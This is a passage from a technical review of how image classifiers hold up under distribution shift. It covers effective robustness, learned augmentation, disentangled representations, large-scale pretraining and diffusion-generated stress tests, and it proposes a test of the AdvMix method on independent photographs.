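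Here acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β is a function that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. It comes from a straight line fitted to the results of ordinarily trained networks, after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, an increase from 98% to 99% is larger than one from 50% to 51% because it halves the errors.

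In their example, one network's accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 75% on shifted ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. If ordinary networks with these clean accuracies typically scored 68% and 80% on the shifted images, the first network would have an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4.

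A network with high effective robustness can still be a poor choice if its clean accuracy is low. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images compared with the same network without the robustness method. A useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

This distinction affects how to interpret GAT's result on cars and cats, where accuracy rose by half a point on LSUN and from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet photographs. If the line had a slope of 1 on the converted scale, the LSUN improvement alone would predict 92.1% on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain may therefore come entirely from a slightly better classifier.

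### Does robustness to synthetic changes predict the rest?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with a robustness method such as norm-bounded adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data. For the networks with ordinary training, clean accuracy closely predicted accuracy on new photographs. A fitted line explained practically all of the variance on ImageNetV2 and 95% on ObjectNet.

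Robustness to synthetic changes barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the other networks, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with average accuracy on simulated corruptions, which explains only about 6% of the variance in effective robustness, and −0.05 with resistance to norm-bounded attacks. Accuracy on some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, was a better predictor, but networks trained on those corruptions still had little effective robustness on new photographs.

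Norm-bounded training made networks more consistent across neighbouring video frames. On one video dataset, where the score for each clip depends on the worst frame near a chosen one, it gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But it also lowered clean accuracy so much that ResNet-50s trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on those frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

Results were more favourable on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One network with norm-bounded training had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. This may be because such networks rely less on fine detail, as Yin and colleagues found, and a painting often keeps an object's broad shape but not its texture. These results are only weak evidence about performance on new photographs.

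AdvMix's classifiers recognise digits and face attributes, so they could not be part of a comparison of ImageNet networks. The comparison still matters for judging AdvMix because it shows that a large gain on synthetic test images can come with no gain on real ones.

### Learned augmentation compared with other methods

A later DeepMind study, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), came closer to testing the idea behind AdvMix. The team, which included three AdvMix authors, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. The paper cites AdvMix as an example of learned augmentation but does not include it in the comparison.

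For each dataset, they chose one attribute as the label and another as the nuisance factor. For the tissue slides of Camelyon17, these are again the presence of a tumour and the hospital. They then created three kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** apart from a few exceptions, all the training slides from some hospitals show tumours and all those from the others do not.
- **Low-data drift:** the training set has only a few slides from certain hospitals.
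- **Unseen data shift:** the training set has no slides from those hospitals.

The learned augmentation used StarGAN, a network that redraws an image with a different value of the nuisance factor, for example as if another hospital had made the slide. The classifier trained on these redrawn images with their original class labels. This resembles RandMix but needs a nuisance label for every training image.

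| Shift | Best on average | Also helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation | Random crops and colour changes, pretraining on ImageNet |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining on ImageNet | Learned augmentation, random crops and colour changes, most methods for learning invariant features |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining on ImageNet, random crops and colour changes | Learned augmentation, DANN |

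DANN trains a classifier to use features from which a second network cannot predict the nuisance value. Wiles and colleagues tested disentangling with a β-VAE, an autoencoder that encourages independent factors. It did much worse than the methods in the table, and they group it with the approaches that brought limited or no improvement.

This is good evidence that redrawing the nuisance factor works when it is correlated with the label in training, which is the problem AdvMix is meant to solve. It is weaker evidence about everyday photographs, because four of the six datasets show simple shapes or toys. The other two, Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, come from WILDS, but the team created the spurious correlations in both by selecting images.

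The ranking of methods changed on the natural split of those two datasets. Hand-designed augmentation or DANN did best on slides from new hospitals. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, switching to a vision transformer or even a simple network without convolutions did best. Pretraining was the best method on the simpler datasets but not on either of these.

The choice of variation mattered as much as the method. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of coloured objects but reduced accuracy on the tissue slides. The right choice depends on the task, which is also why AdvMix's split is unsafe for skin conditions.

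### Disentangled codes and unfamiliar values

If a representation separates an image's factors, a network using it should cope with new combinations of those factors and perhaps with new values. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* by training more than 2,000 models with 17 methods. The models had to read factors such as an object's colour, size and position from the image.

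The most realistic of their four datasets, MPI3D, contains photographs of objects attached to a robot arm. They divided it into training and test images in four ways. In the random split, both sets cover the same values. The composition split tests unseen combinations of familiar values, the interpolation split tests values between those in training, and the extrapolation split tests values beyond them. A score of 100 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average, and a negative score means worse ones.

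| Method | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 79.4 | −6.2 | 10.9 | −9.9 |
| Ada-GVAE | 64.5 | −3.3 | 9.5 | −3.6 |
| SlowVAE | 89.0 | −16.6 | −10.9 | −31.5 |
| PCL | 95.8 | 10.7 | 21.8 | −4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |

The first four methods learn disentangled codes, and all of them scored below zero on extrapolation. They include Ada-GVAE, the method for paired images by Locatello, Poole and colleagues, which has a proof of identifiability. That proof assumes unlimited data and covers only the training distribution, not values outside it. An ordinary ResNet-50 did better than all four on every split, and pretraining more than doubled its extrapolation score.

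The composition scores are particularly relevant to AdvMix because it depends on recombining familiar factors. The ResNet-50's score fell from 100 to about 26 on new combinations, and three of the four disentangling methods scored below zero.

Schott and colleagues also checked whether successful disentanglement would help. When they gave the final prediction network the true factor values instead of a learned code, it scored above 99 on every split. Models with better disentanglement also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.63. Disentanglement can therefore help in principle, but the methods did not learn good enough codes.

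These tests are stricter than image classification requires, because a classifier only has to recognise the object under unfamiliar lighting, not identify the lighting. When only one factor had an unfamiliar value, the networks predicted the other factors with close to their usual accuracy, though their predictions varied more. Their predictions of the unfamiliar factor moved toward the average of the training data.

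The experiments also test networks that take images as input, whereas AdvMix generates images from a disentangled code. However, Schott and colleagues cite work by Jahanian and colleagues showing that GANs do not generalize beyond their training data either. Collecting more varied photographs is therefore the more reliable way to cover lighting that the generator has not learned.

### Large and varied pretraining

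The main alternative to generating variants is training on a larger and more varied dataset. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, this was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5.

These were small gains for so much data. One of the strongest networks was trained on 300 million extra images and lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2.

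The amount of training data alone does not seem to determine effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues reduced the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. They suggest that the variety or the quality of the labels may make the difference.

Pretraining also had mixed results in the tests by Schott and colleagues. It raised the ResNet-50's extrapolation score by 32 points on the robot-arm photographs, but by only 1.5 points on generated faces. On simple 3D scenes, the score fell from 62.8 to 46.1, although results there varied widely between runs.

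Natural shifts remain difficult for many current models, even though they learn from far larger collections of captioned images. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* reports an accuracy of 27.1% on ImageNet-A for a group of networks that included DINOv2, EVA-02 and several versions of CLIP. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that its makers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, warns that models with strong results on everyday photographs may do much worse when the lighting or viewpoint is unusual.

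Pretraining can also be combined with a search for the classifier's weaknesses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, look for the parts of an image whose removal pushes the classifier toward a wrong class. They blur or smooth those parts and train on the result with the original label. A classifier that recognises swans only by the head, for example, then has to learn the neck and wings as well. With a CLIP model, they report gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R.

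The larger gain on ImageNet-R suggests that the search adds robustness beyond what pretraining provides, but part of the gain may only restore robustness that CLIP lost during ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet-R also consists of renditions rather than new photographs. Because the method uses no generator, the results do not show whether realistic variants would help more than hiding parts of the image.

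A fair comparison with pretraining also has to account for the generator's training images, since some of the benefit of generated variants may come from this extra data. One way to check is to pretrain the classifier on those same images and measure how much the variants still add.

Pretraining is practical because one model can serve many tasks and nobody has to decide which part of a latent code is irrelevant. But it does not remove a shortcut from the data used for the final task. Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining did not help on Camelyon17 when the hospital was correlated with the label, and that learned augmentation was the best method on average for that kind of shift. Redrawing the nuisance factor is therefore better supported than pretraining when the shortcut is known.

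### Stress tests in the "Goldilocks Zone"

The Goldilocks study tests whether current models can handle changes that a search has chosen to be difficult. Its name refers to images that differ more from ordinary photographs than norm-bounded perturbations do, but less than sketches or paintings. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* describes the procedure as follows:

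1. Start from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. Ask a language model for ten edits. Each adds another object or creature, changes the main object's appearance, or changes the setting.
3. Discard captions that a second language model rates as too improbable.
4. Generate one image from each remaining caption with a diffusion model.
5. Discard images in which an object detector cannot find the labelled object.
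6. Keep the image on which a ResNet-50 has the highest loss, and add another edit to its caption. Do this for three rounds in all.

In one example, the dragonfly ends up on a porcelain teacup, in front of a blurred pond and surrounded by tiny planets. When the team tested stronger models on the images, accuracy fell by about 45% across five classification datasets covering general objects, food, cars, scenes and textures. In a similar test with a different weak model guiding the search, vision-language models answering questions about images lost about 23%.

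Accuracy fell with each edit. In one comparison, four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after one edit, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Accuracy declined similarly on images from two other diffusion models. Images generated from the unedited captions changed the classifiers' accuracy by no more than about 1%, which shows that generated images were not difficult in themselves.

ResNet-50s trained to resist norm-bounded attacks or distribution shifts did not do significantly better than an ordinary ResNet-50. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to synthetic changes seldom carries over to natural ones. The team did not train any classifier on the new images, so the study does not show whether adversarial training on them would help.

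The 45% figure probably overstates how often these models would fail on real photographs. The test images come from a diffusion model and are meant to be difficult, and an object detector checks their labels. Seven people checked the detector's decisions on a sample of 699 images. They agreed with it on 521, but found that it had rejected 99 images that contained the labelled object and accepted 79 that did not.

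The team calls the detector's 84% score recall in one place and precision in another. Depending on which is right, between 13% and 16% of the images it accepted lacked the labelled object. The search can make this worse, for the same reason that AdvMix's search makes label leakage worse. On ImageNet, about five images per starting photograph passed the filters in the first round. If 14% of accepted images lack the object, and these errors are independent, 53% of such groups of five contain at least one image without the object, and the search is then likely to choose it.

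Another problem is that many images contain two recognisable objects. Adding an object or creature lowered accuracy more than changing the setting or the main object's appearance. A hot-air balloon was one of the most effective additions. For three models that had not guided the search, accuracy was 11.9 points lower with the balloon than with other edits. ImageNet has its own class for balloons, so a classifier that outputs "balloon" may be correct about an object in the image. Yeo and colleagues had the same problem when their search added an elephant beside a giraffe.

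The study compared its generated images with the real photographs in ImageNet-A, limiting both to the same classes. Accuracy was 22.6% on the generated images after three edits and 27.1% on the photographs. People had selected those photographs for their difficulty, so the comparison shows that some real images are about as hard for these models, but not how common such images are.

### Direct tests on independent photographs

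Gowal and colleagues did not test AdvMix on independently collected photographs, and the learned augmentation in Wiles and colleagues' comparison used a different generator and no search. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that AdvMix improves accuracy on such photographs.

Some related methods have been tested this way. GAT gained 0.6 points on ImageNet cars and cats, about what we would expect from its higher clean accuracy. VIAT's result is more encouraging. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet by 1.5 points with almost no change on ImageNet, so most of that gain would count as effective robustness. Training on random views gained only 0.1 points, which suggests that VIAT's gain came from its search for adversarial views, though single runs of the two methods could differ this much by chance.

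A similar test would be fairly easy for AdvMix's smile detector. Researchers could train several ordinary detectors of different accuracy on CelebA, test them on the 4,000 photographs of GENKI-4K, and fit a line relating the two accuracies. If AdvMix scored above that line, its accuracy on GENKI-4K would be higher than its accuracy on CelebA predicts. At about 90% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two detectors is about 0.6 points, so the set is large enough to detect a gain of two points. Including RandMix and a detector pretrained on the generator's face images would show how much of any gain came from the adversarial search.
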